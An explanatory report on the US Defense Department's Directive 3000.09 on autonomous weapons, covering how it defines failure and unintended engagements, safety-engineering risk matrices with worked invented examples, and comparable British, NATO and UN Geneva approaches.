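# Military rules for reducing the probability and consequences of failure in autonomous weapons

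## The rule and the weapons it covers

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the standing American policy on weapons that can find, choose or attack targets with little help from a person. It applies to the whole department and covers them from design and testing to use in war. Of the three purposes on its first page, two are administrative and the third is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" in these weapons that "could lead to unintended engagements".

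In military language, an engagement is an attack on a target. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to hit, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The term "failure" here covers enemy jamming and human error as well as faulty code.

Reducing the probability of a failure and reducing its consequences require different measures. Suppose an automatic gun on a warship might mistake a friendly helicopter for an incoming missile. Engineers can make the mistake rarer, for example with a better radar. They can also make it less harmful by narrowing the arc in which the gun may fire or by giving a sailor a switch to stop the gun. A weapon can still be dangerous if its designers address only one of the two, because even a very rare error may cause serious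 harm.

This approach comes from system safety engineering, which developed in American missile and aircraft programmes in the 1950s and 1960s. Engineers list the ways a system could cause an accident, rate each by severity and likelihood, and then design out or contain the worst. The 2023 directive refers designers to the Pentagon's standard for this work, Military Standard 882E.

(The Trump administration prefers the name Department of War, a secondary title under an executive order of 5 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). "The Pentagon" does for both names.)

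### Three classes of weapon

The classes differ mainly in whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack.

Some loitering munitions fit the definition. These small, expendable aircraft carry a warhead and circle an area until they find a target to dive on. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gives Russia's V2U as an example. Outside observers can't easily tell how often such weapons choose their own targets in combat, because the wreckage looks much the same whether the drone picked the target or a pilot steered it there.

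A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives "fire and forget" guided missiles as the standard example. With the American Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, the gunner chooses a tank, locks the missile's seeker onto it, fires and takes cover while the missile steers itself. The Pentagon allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

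Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that select and engage targets without further input but are designed to let an operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A familiar example is the Phalanx, a radar-directed 20-millimetre gun on US Navy ships. In its automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, assesses the threat and fires, because a missile skimming the sea may leave the crew only seconds to respond. A sailor can order it to hold fire. Many autonomous weapons need senior review, which is approval by top Pentagon officials. Guns like the Phalanx are exempt when they defend a crewed ship against objects such as missiles in an attack too fast or too large for people to handle.

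These definitions are less clear when applied to particular weapons, such as a homing missile that locks on after launch. Its seeker, the sensor in the nose, switches on only near the end of the flight, so the crew fires at a place where they expect the target to be. The Department of Defense still counts the missile as semi-autonomous if it relies on tactics and procedures that maximise the probability that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area of sea or sky it can search when it switches on.

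An example with invented but reasonable numbers shows how much depends on those procedures. A crew fires at a warship 100 kilometres away, and the missile, flying at 900 kilometres an hour, takes just under seven minutes to arrive. A ferry making 20 knots covers about four kilometres in that time. If the seeker searches an area ten kilometres across, a ferry that was well outside the area at launch can be inside it when the seeker turns on. The missile then has two ships in view and no operator to choose between them. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because of the crew's planning, not its hardware, and that planning could only make it likely that the seeker would find the warship alone.

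An operator may select a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. A drone sent against one column on one road can therefore be semi-autonomous, while the same drone with the same software is acting as an autonomous weapon if the operator sends it to attack any tank of a given model in the valley.

A weapon's class also depends on how it is meant to be used, so an inspector could not always determine the class from the weapon alone. A semi-autonomous missile that veers off and hits a bystander has failed, but it is still semi-autonomous. However, when officials decide which approvals a weapon needs, they treat one with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous, even if its users expect to leave the autonomous mode off.

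American policy prohibits none of the three classes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, the United States does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, quotes an unnamed defence official who claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, which does not contain the phrase and defines an autonomous weapon as a machine that attacks without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding whether, where and for how long to switch the weapon on.

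### What falls outside

The scope is wide in some directions. It takes in non-lethal force as well as lethal, and non-kinetic force, such as jamming, as well as bullets and explosives. But the Department of Defense excludes seven things:

- cyber capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance by wire or laser
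- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Most of these exclusions are easy to understand. A shell that falls where the gunner aimed it does not need a policy on autonomy, and a reconnaissance drone is out of scope until someone fits it with a missile. The exclusion of mines is less obvious, because an armed mine goes off without any further decision by a person and so comes close to what an ordinary reader would call an autonomous weapon. Other policies and treaties deal with mines.

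People now argue about the last exclusion. Militaries increasingly use software that merges sensor data and proposes targets, and this software may not be connected to any weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating this whole chain of software as a weapon system in its own right and rewriting the definition to match. Tan, as his title suggests, would rather update the existing definitions than replace them.

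The CSIS position addresses a real gap. The 2023 definitions plainly cover a function that cues targets to an operator when it is part of a weapon system, but it is much less clear whether they cover the same function on a server at headquarters. Yet if the server mislabels a school as a barracks and an officer accepts the label, the result is the kind of engagement that the directive exists to prevent. The wider definition is hard to limit, however, because a map database can also put a strike in the wrong place, and testing every database as a weapon would be a poor use of a test range's time.

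### The basic testing terms

The Department of Defense requires the same kinds of checks, including testing, for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon in scope, whichever purchasing route the programme takes. A weapon's class does affect who must approve it.

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. A drone that recognises tanks in daylight, as specified, passes verification but fails validation if the unit that receives it fights mostly at dusk. During design, engineers carry out developmental testing to find faults and measure performance against the requirements. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the system in realistic conditions so that evaluators can judge whether it is fit for its intended use.

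Together with training and doctrine, these checks should give "sufficient confidence" on three points. The weapon should function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It should finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and otherwise break off or return to the operator for more input. It should also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which is the rule's opening aim. The first point goes beyond ordinary accident prevention, which doesn't have to account for an enemy trying to cause failures.

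### From 2012 to the missing update

The Department of Defense issued the first version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), on 21 November 2012 and first amended it in May 2017. The 2012 version already included the safety aim. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported on the directive the week after its release, quoted the same phrase about probability and consequences that appears in the 2023 text. The 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon shortens the 2012 definition's "human operator" to "operator", which makes little difference because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

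Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the second version, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It was 24 pages long, up from 15, and added material on ethical principles for artificial intelligence, a flowchart for officials and a working group to support the reviews. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, found no major new limits on weapon development. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told reporters that the new directive "doesn't change the approval requirements" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

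The third version of the directive should exist by now. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broad order on artificial intelligence in defence and intelligence that also sets terms for suppliers. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

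No new text appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. In late July, Tan described the update as pending. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* still treated it as forthcoming in the week of the deadline. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported on the Pentagon's timetable for a new headquarters to run its scattered drone efforts, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, and mentioned no new directive.

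The lack of a published update is only weak evidence, though, that the directive has not been updated. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the military picks targets but did not publish the new version, which refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The public learned of it from a Bloomberg report, carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon could have updated the directive in the same way, but that would break with its past practice. It released both earlier versions, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the second as proof of its commitment to being a "transparent global leader". A late update seems likelier than a secret one, but nobody can confirm this from public documents.

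Nobody outside can therefore say whether the new version will keep the words "probability and consequences". Trump's memorandum neither repeats the phrase nor mentions unintended engagements. It instead requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for. Both concern how often a system fails. Controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, comes closest to the old aim of reducing the consequences of failure, because an operator who can correct a failing weapon can limit the damage. None of the four terms refers to how bad a failure would be. A drafter could keep the old wording alongside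 the new terms without contradiction, or drop it and still comply with the memorandum.

Congress may also change the rules. On 5 June, the same day as the memorandum, the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive. A Senate panel approved more detailed rules, but these face an uncertain path through the full Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. For now, the 2023 text is the latest public version of the directive.

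## What counts as a failure and how much risk is acceptable

The Department of Defense's 2023 definition of failure is broad, covering any "actual or perceived" loss of intended function and any inability of a weapon "to perform as intended or designed". Its listed causes include human error, faulty code, jamming, lost communications, decoys, tampering in the supply chain and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

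Under the directive, a weapon that works as designed has still failed if an enemy tricks it, although most branches of engineering would not count that as a failure. The failure rate therefore depends partly on the enemy, and anyone who quotes one is assuming something about what the enemy will do. A drone might mistake one lorry in 500 for a missile launcher on a test range, but do much worse against an army that builds decoy launchers out of plywood.

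The word "perceived" widens the definition further, to include failures in which every component works. For example, if a confusing display convinces a crew that their gun is malfunctioning, they may switch it off in the middle of an attack.

The glossary then limits the Pentagon's duty to minimise failures to those that end in an unintended engagement. Designers meet this duty once such engagements are rare enough, and do little enough harm, to count as "acceptable" while the weapon still does its job. They do not have to reach "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

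### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The sentence about acceptable levels is new. The rest of the definition of failure is almost unchanged from the Department of Defense's 2012 text, and the list of causes is the same except for one reworded phrase.

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, takes the new sentence to mean that the Pentagon does not expect zero failures (*NOTEWORTHY*, Center for a New American Security, 2023). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that "never engaging targets" might be the right policy for autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control.

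Scharre's reading is hard to fault, since any weapon that fires has some chance of hitting the wrong thing. But the drafters could have acknowledged this and still required the lowest risk that the mission allows. Designers would then have to keep improving a weapon for as long as the improvements did not interfere with its job, whereas "acceptable levels" allows them to stop earlier.

In 2012, an unintended engagement was defined as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that human operators did not intend to target. The 2023 definition replaced "resulting in damage to" with "against" and referred to "commanders or operators" instead of human operators. Both versions include unacceptable collateral damage.

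Human Rights Watch argues that the switch to "against" seems to limit the term to attacks on the wrong target and exclude other unintended harm, such as harm to civilians when a weapon damages civilian infrastructure. An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing on 30 January 2023 that the change was meant to broaden the definition to cover anything a weapon wrongly targets.

Each side is right about a different kind of event. If a missile homes in on a bus but misses and damages nothing, only the 2023 wording covers the shot. If a missile hits the ammunition truck its operator chose and fragments cut a hospital's power line, the 2012 wording plainly covers the damage to the line, because nobody meant to target it. The 2023 wording covers that damage only if it goes beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Human Rights Watch's own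 example could still qualify under that test, so the 2023 wording gives up less coverage than the organization's criticism suggests.

The old wording was also too broad. Read literally, it classed any collateral damage as an unintended engagement, even damage that a commander had foreseen and lawfully accepted, so it would have covered nearly every strike in a town.

The addition of commanders, which has drawn less attention, matters when an operator deliberately attacks something that the commander had ruled out. The operator intended that target, so the first half of the 2012 definition did not cover the attack. The 2023 definition does cover it, at least if "or" means that either person's lack of intent is enough.

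The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Schiff introduced on 8 June, would make damage the test again. It refers to force "resulting in damage" and drops the word "unacceptable" before collateral damage. It keeps the comparison with the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, so the change may make little practical difference.

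Elsewhere, the 2023 text is looser in one respect and stricter in another. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures. Now they have to provide "sufficient confidence" of this, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch counts six uses of the phrase in the new text and none in the old. The new wording is more realistic, because no amount of testing could ensure such robustness. The rules for senior review became stricter. In 2012, officials had to check that a design minimised the probability "or" the consequences of failures, and in 2023 "or" became "and". A designer can therefore no longer satisfy reviewers by making a catastrophic error rare while doing nothing to limit its consequences.

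Human Rights Watch also regrets that the Pentagon deleted several references to "control", including the aim of preventing "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The official at the briefing said the change was for technical accuracy. The 2023 policy still covers hijacking, with repeated references to unauthorised parties interfering with a weapon.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a drone looking for tanks dives on an inflatable decoy. This is a failure, since decoys are on the list of causes. It is probably also an unintended engagement, because the operator meant to destroy a real tank. The harm is one wasted drone. If the enemy had tied the decoy to the roof of a clinic, the same error would be a disaster, even though its probability, and therefore the error rate, would be the same.

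A weapon can work as designed and still kill civilians. Suppose a loitering munition hits its target, a rocket launcher, and also kills a family in the house next door. If the commander expected deaths on that scale and the law allowed the strike, there was no failure and no unintended engagement. The family's deaths then fall outside the directive's central aim, but the policy still covers such risks, because senior reviewers must check before development begins that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets.

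If nobody expected the family to be there, an investigator could instead call the outcome a failure caused by an unanticipated situation. A failure is an inability to perform "as intended or designed", and a weapon can work as designed without doing what its commander intended. The classification therefore depends largely on what the commander foresaw and whether anyone recorded it.

The directive sets a higher standard than lawfulness, so hitting a lawful target that the commander did not mean to hit is still an unintended engagement. For example, a drone sent to destroy an air-defence radar might destroy an enemy supply truck instead. The law of war permits an attack on the truck, but the higher standard is right because the truck might have been carrying prisoners, or the commander might have left that road alone so that the enemy would retreat along it.

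If a ship's gun ignores an incoming missile and sailors die, the gun has failed on any reading. But nobody used force, so there was no unintended engagement and the duty to minimise does not apply. The glossary's condition that risk be reduced "while meeting mission objectives" is the only part of the definition of minimising that reflects the sailors' interests. It stops a designer from reducing risk by making the gun unable to defend the ship.

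The ship's gun, like every such weapon, involves a trade-off between stopping threats and sparing friendly forces. Suppose that with one software setting the gun stops 99 of every 100 missiles and fires on one friendly aircraft in every 1,000 that pass. With a stricter setting it stops 90 missiles in 100 and fires on one friendly aircraft in 100,000. Under the 2023 definition of "minimise", either setting could be lawful policy. The word's ordinary meaning would favour the stricter setting, and would favour switching the gun off over both. The choice between the settings depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft the ship expects to meet, and on how the Navy weighs a lost ship against a lost aircrew.

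A 2026 proposal for reporting AI incidents at the Pentagon would cover more of these events. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, from the law firm Wiley, the proposal includes events in which an AI system causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse. Near misses would qualify, as would the silent gun if AI controlled it.

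### The risk matrix

Military Standard 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), sets out the engineering method for judging whether a risk is acceptable. It covers everything from trucks to missiles. It defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm, and risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and probability.

Mishaps are grouped into four categories of severity. A Catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, do significant, irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. A Critical one could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A Marginal one could cause someone to miss at least a day of work, or cost between $100,000 and $1 million. A Negligible one falls below the Marginal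 thresholds.

The scale is better suited to workshop accidents than to weapons because it puts one death in the same category as 300. A gun that might hit a two-seat training aircraft gets the same score as one that might hit an airliner.

Probability has five levels, plus a sixth, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. The standard describes the levels in words and treats Improbable as generally less than one in a million. For the other levels, the table below uses example figures from an appendix. These figures give the chance of a mishap over the life of one item, such as one gun or one vehicle.

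| Probability over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

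The level of risk determines who can accept it. Under the Pentagon's purchasing rules, a programme manager may accept a Medium or Low risk. A Serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes. A High risk goes to the component acquisition executive, the chief weapons buyer of the Army, Navy or Air Force. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the weapon's users must formally agree first.

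Organisations may adapt the matrix if their service approves. The Air Force has approved an adapted version for its AEDC test centre in Tennessee, which treats Medium risks as Low and lets a squadron commander or director approve both. Staff there review these risks every three years, or sooner if someone modifies the system.

Engineers can't estimate software's chance of failing from records of worn-out parts, so they assign each software function one of five control categories. In category 1, "autonomous", the software controls dangerous hardware and nothing can intervene to prevent a mishap. In category 2, "semi-autonomous", there is time for an independent safeguard or an operator to act. Category 3 software needs another person or device to complete its command. Category 4 software only supplies information that influences decisions, and category 5 software has no effect on safety. The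 directive uses "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" differently. It classes an operator-supervised gun as an autonomous weapon, but the gun's firing software could fall in category 2 if the crew has time to stop it.

The control category and the severity together determine how much checking the software needs. At the most demanding level, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they skip any of this work, the programme records a High risk.

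The 2012 edition is still in force, with amendments. Hales (2023) told an industry conference, in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, that Change 1, of 27 September 2023, added a definition of civilian harm. The definition covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects that result from military operations, intended or not, so harm to the family next to the rocket launcher would count. The Pentagon plan behind the change called for design features such as a pre-planned way to abort a weapon after launch.

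The Pentagon briefing *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. A full successor, 882F, was only a possibility at that time. In June 2026, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in the GlobalSpec standards catalogue, still listed the amended 2012 edition as the most current.

### One hazard worked through

For example, one hazard of an air-defence battery with an automatic mode is that it misidentifies a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. The mishap is a shot-down aircraft and a dead crew, so the severity is Catastrophic. All the figures that follow are invented.

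The safety team estimates that the battery will misidentify one in every 10,000 friendly aircraft that fly past. Over its service life, 5,000 will fly past, so the chance of at least one fatal error is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 39 per cent. That probability is classed as Frequent, and the risk as High.

The engineers then add an independent check against flight plans, which catches 99 errors in 100 and reduces the error rate to one in a million per aircraft. The probability level, however, depends on the chance of an error over the battery's whole life, which is still about 0.5 per cent. That makes the level Occasional rather than Improbable, so the risk remains High.

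Next, commanders agree to use the automatic mode only during missile raids, when a tenth of friendly flights take place. The lifetime chance falls to 0.05 per cent. The probability is now Remote and the risk Serious, so a programme executive officer can accept it. The team would have to cut the chance by a further factor of 500 to bring the risk down to Medium. The risk of a Catastrophic mishap cannot be rated Low at any probability unless designers eliminate the hazard.

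Restricting the automatic mode is a procedure, and crews under fire may not follow it. The standard ranks procedures and training last among its remedies and advises against relying on them alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. The team has followed that advice, since the flight-plan check comes before the restriction. But the final reduction in risk, from High to Serious, depends entirely on crews obeying the restriction.

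The Army might buy 100 of these batteries. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them shoots down a friendly aircraft is about 5 per cent. But the batteries run identical software, so their errors may be strongly correlated.

It is also unclear who represents the aircrew. When a weapon enters service, a user representative must agree to a Serious risk, but that person represents the weapon's users, in this case the soldiers with the battery. The pilots overhead may belong to another service or another country, and civilians on an airliner have no representative at this stage.

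### An aim without a number

The matrix ranks risks but sets no limit on acceptable risk. Military Standard 882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so even a High risk is acceptable if that authority formally accepts it. The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), also tied acceptability to that authority's decision.

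The directive gives no number for "acceptable" either. It does require a weapon's testing to be consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a drone with a large warhead needs stronger evidence than one that fires a net, but the directive doesn't specify how much stronger.

Under one clause, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology official, oversees "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre expects this to help answer how safe a weapon must be before officials approve it, but that may be optimistic. The clause is part of a sentence about research priorities, and it sets no deadline and no duty to publish. The criteria for senior review do not mention the thresholds, so officials could approve a weapon that missed them, or approve one before any existed.

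### Munitions that do have numbers

Weapons engineers have worked to fixed safety figures for decades. A fuze is the device that sets off a warhead. The American design standard for fuzes, Military Standard 1316, requires the safety system to keep the chance that a fuze arms or goes off before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence to one in a million or less. Looser limits apply after that.

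Fuze designers can show that they meet this figure because the standard requires at least two independent safety features, and an engineer can test each one separately and multiply the failure rates. If two features each fail once in a thousand times, and they really are independent, both fail together once in a million times.

Some rules limit how many weapons may remain dangerous after use. Under the amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must disable enough of the rest that no more than one in 1,000 mines still works after 120 days. Mines are very simple autonomous devices, and the directive excludes them, but they have a numerical standard that far more capable weapons lack.

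Cluster munitions are a less encouraging precedent. They scatter small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area, and any that do not explode can kill civilians years later. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 American forces should use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. In November 2017, with the deadline a year away and too few compliant replacements, the Pentagon let commanders keep the older stocks. It still applied the 1 per cent limit to new purchases.

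Tests of submunitions have also been poor predictors of how often they fail in war. Israel's M85 submunition, which had a self-destruct device, had a reported failure rate of around 1 per cent or less in tests. Clearance specialists who examined strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war put the rate there at about 10 per cent.

### Whether to fix a number

A fixed number would make it harder for officials to relax the standard under pressure. An official who wants a drone in the field by spring can persuade himself that its error rate is acceptable, particularly if nobody defined "acceptable" before the test results arrived. That is harder to do if the limit is 1 percent and the measured rate is 3 percent. A number also gives manufacturers a target that the Pentagon can write into a contract, and it gives Congress something to check. When the Pentagon abandoned its 2018 deadline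 for cluster munitions, outsiders could at least see that it had done so and how far it was from meeting the standard.

Opponents can point out that an autonomous weapon faces an enemy who studies it, while a fuze in a crate faces heat, damp and rough handling. If an army learns how to make school buses look like rocket launchers to a particular drone, the drone's earlier error rate becomes a poor guide to how often it will fail. The locks in a fuze can fail independently, but two image classifiers trained on similar pictures may well make the same mistake, so multiplying their error rates could underestimate the chance that both are wrong. The number of tests needed to demonstrate a very low error rate is also a practical problem.

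No single limit would suit all weapons. One unintended engagement per 1,000 attacks might be tolerable for a torpedo in an empty stretch of ocean, where it is unlikely to hit people, but unacceptable for a drone over a city. A limit strict enough for the drone would keep useful torpedoes out of service, while a looser one would leave people in the city without enough protection. The British test of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" avoids this problem because it takes into account the cost of further precautions instead of setting a fixed limit.

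These objections are much weaker against a separate number for each weapon, fixed before testing and tied to stated conditions. For example, officials might require a drone to attack no more than one in every 10,000 civilian vehicles it encounters by day, on open roads, with a listed set of decoys in use. If the enemy invents a new decoy, the figure no longer applies and the drone needs more tests. The directive already requires further testing when changes in the operational environment call for it, and Military Standard 882E already requires each programme to document the numerical definitions of probability that it uses. The Under Secretary could set the minimum thresholds in this form without a new directive.

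## How other militaries and alliances state the aim

Britain, NATO, China and the states negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva all accept that such weapons can fail. None of their texts on military AI gives a maximum failure rate. The texts differ on when designers may stop making a weapon safer, and on whether some weapons are too unpredictable to use.

### Britain: as low as reasonably practicable

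The main British text is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a rulebook for the whole of British defence. Its reliability principle, which dates from a 2022 policy paper, requires AI systems to be "suitably reliable" and to perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters". Like the American phrase "acceptable levels", this wording leaves officials to set the acceptable limits.

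The ministry's research laboratory helped create the AI Knowledge Tree, a training tool that asks project teams to discuss how to decide whether a system is "suitably" reliable. The policy's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, might help them, but it is not public, according to the AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936* page, so outsiders can't see how teams answer the question.

Britain also has an older and more demanding standard from workplace law, which requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The UK MOD's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* extends this duty to all defence activities. For equipment, the UK MOD's *Journey to ALARP* (2019), a set of training slides, quotes a rule that any safety risks in a product must be "formally assessed, justified and declared to be Tolerable" and ALARP.

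The rule has two parts. "Tolerable" sets an upper limit, above which a risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. In its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggested limits of a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below the limit, the risk must still be reduced as far as is "reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner who died when a tunnel wall collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer can forgo a further precaution only by showing that the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

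Military engineers also use cost-benefit analysis. The UK MOD's *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013) lists the regulator's guidance on it among its references. Weighing cost against benefit means that the standard tightens as technology improves. If a sensor that cost £100,000 last year costs £5,000 today, the risk from a weapon without it may no longer be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even though the weapon is as safe as it was.

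It is much less clear that ALARP protects the people an autonomous weapon is most likely to hit by mistake. The defence secretary's policy, as quoted in the 2019 slides, is to minimise "work-related" deaths and injuries. That plainly covers a soldier who loads a drone and a villager who lives beside the training range. It is harder to apply to a foreign lorry driver whom the drone mistakes for the enemy, because his death is work-related only in a strained sense. British workplace law also generally doesn't apply abroad, so for weapons used there, ALARP is mostly a matter of policy. The ministry could remove the doubt by stating that ALARP applies to unintended engagements.

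The estimate of harm behind an ALARP decision also needs checking against what happens in war. In *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If he is right, British engineers have no good way to find out if they have underestimated it.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

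No such change appears to have become public by early December 2026. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons, including those that detect, select and engage targets, with "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording would already cover a weapon that chose its own targets, provided a commander had decided where and when to release it. The ministry could therefore relax its practice considerably without changing the wording. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls on the government to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing while it spends more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030.

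### NATO and the American-led declaration

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use with its first AI strategy in October 2021, and two of them deal with failure. Under "reliability", AI applications must have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and be tested for safety, security and robustness "within those use cases" throughout their lives. Under "governability", users must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, such as by switching it off.

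These principles correspond roughly to the two halves of the American aim. Reliability is about the probability of failure, and governability is mostly about its consequences. The reference to use cases prevents a military from treating a good test result as approval for other uses. If a drone passes its tests over open desert, NATO's principle gives no support for using it in a port. But the allies did not say how well a system must perform in its tests, or how quickly an operator must be able to stop it.

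The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but not China or Russia. Its signatories agree that states should have "appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures", such as detecting unintended consequences and deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways. NATO gives the same examples. They also agree that testing should be "appropriate and rigorous" and that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons.

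NATO and the declaration agree so closely in part because both took their language from the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The shared language is still useful because allies who fight together need a common vocabulary, but it is weak evidence that dozens of governments reached the same answer independently.

"Mitigate" is also less demanding than "minimize". A state that halves a weapon's failure rate has mitigated the risk, even if an easy change would have halved the rate again.

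### The Geneva talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one objector can block a proposal.

In 2019 the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under the principle most directly related to failure, "risk assessments and mitigation measures" should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying a weapon. The principle doesn't limit how much risk may remain afterwards, so a government that assessed a drone, found it dangerous, made one small improvement and deployed it would have complied.

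Since 2024 a group of government experts has tried to write something more precise. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft, would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also recommends that states limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and that they not let a weapon significantly change its own mission parameters without a person's involvement. The draft states the prohibition firmly but uses "should" for most of the practical measures.

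The draft did not mention predictability or reliability. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked the negotiators to restore both, along with traceability and explainability, because people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without them. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, did so in the draft of July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), this version required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

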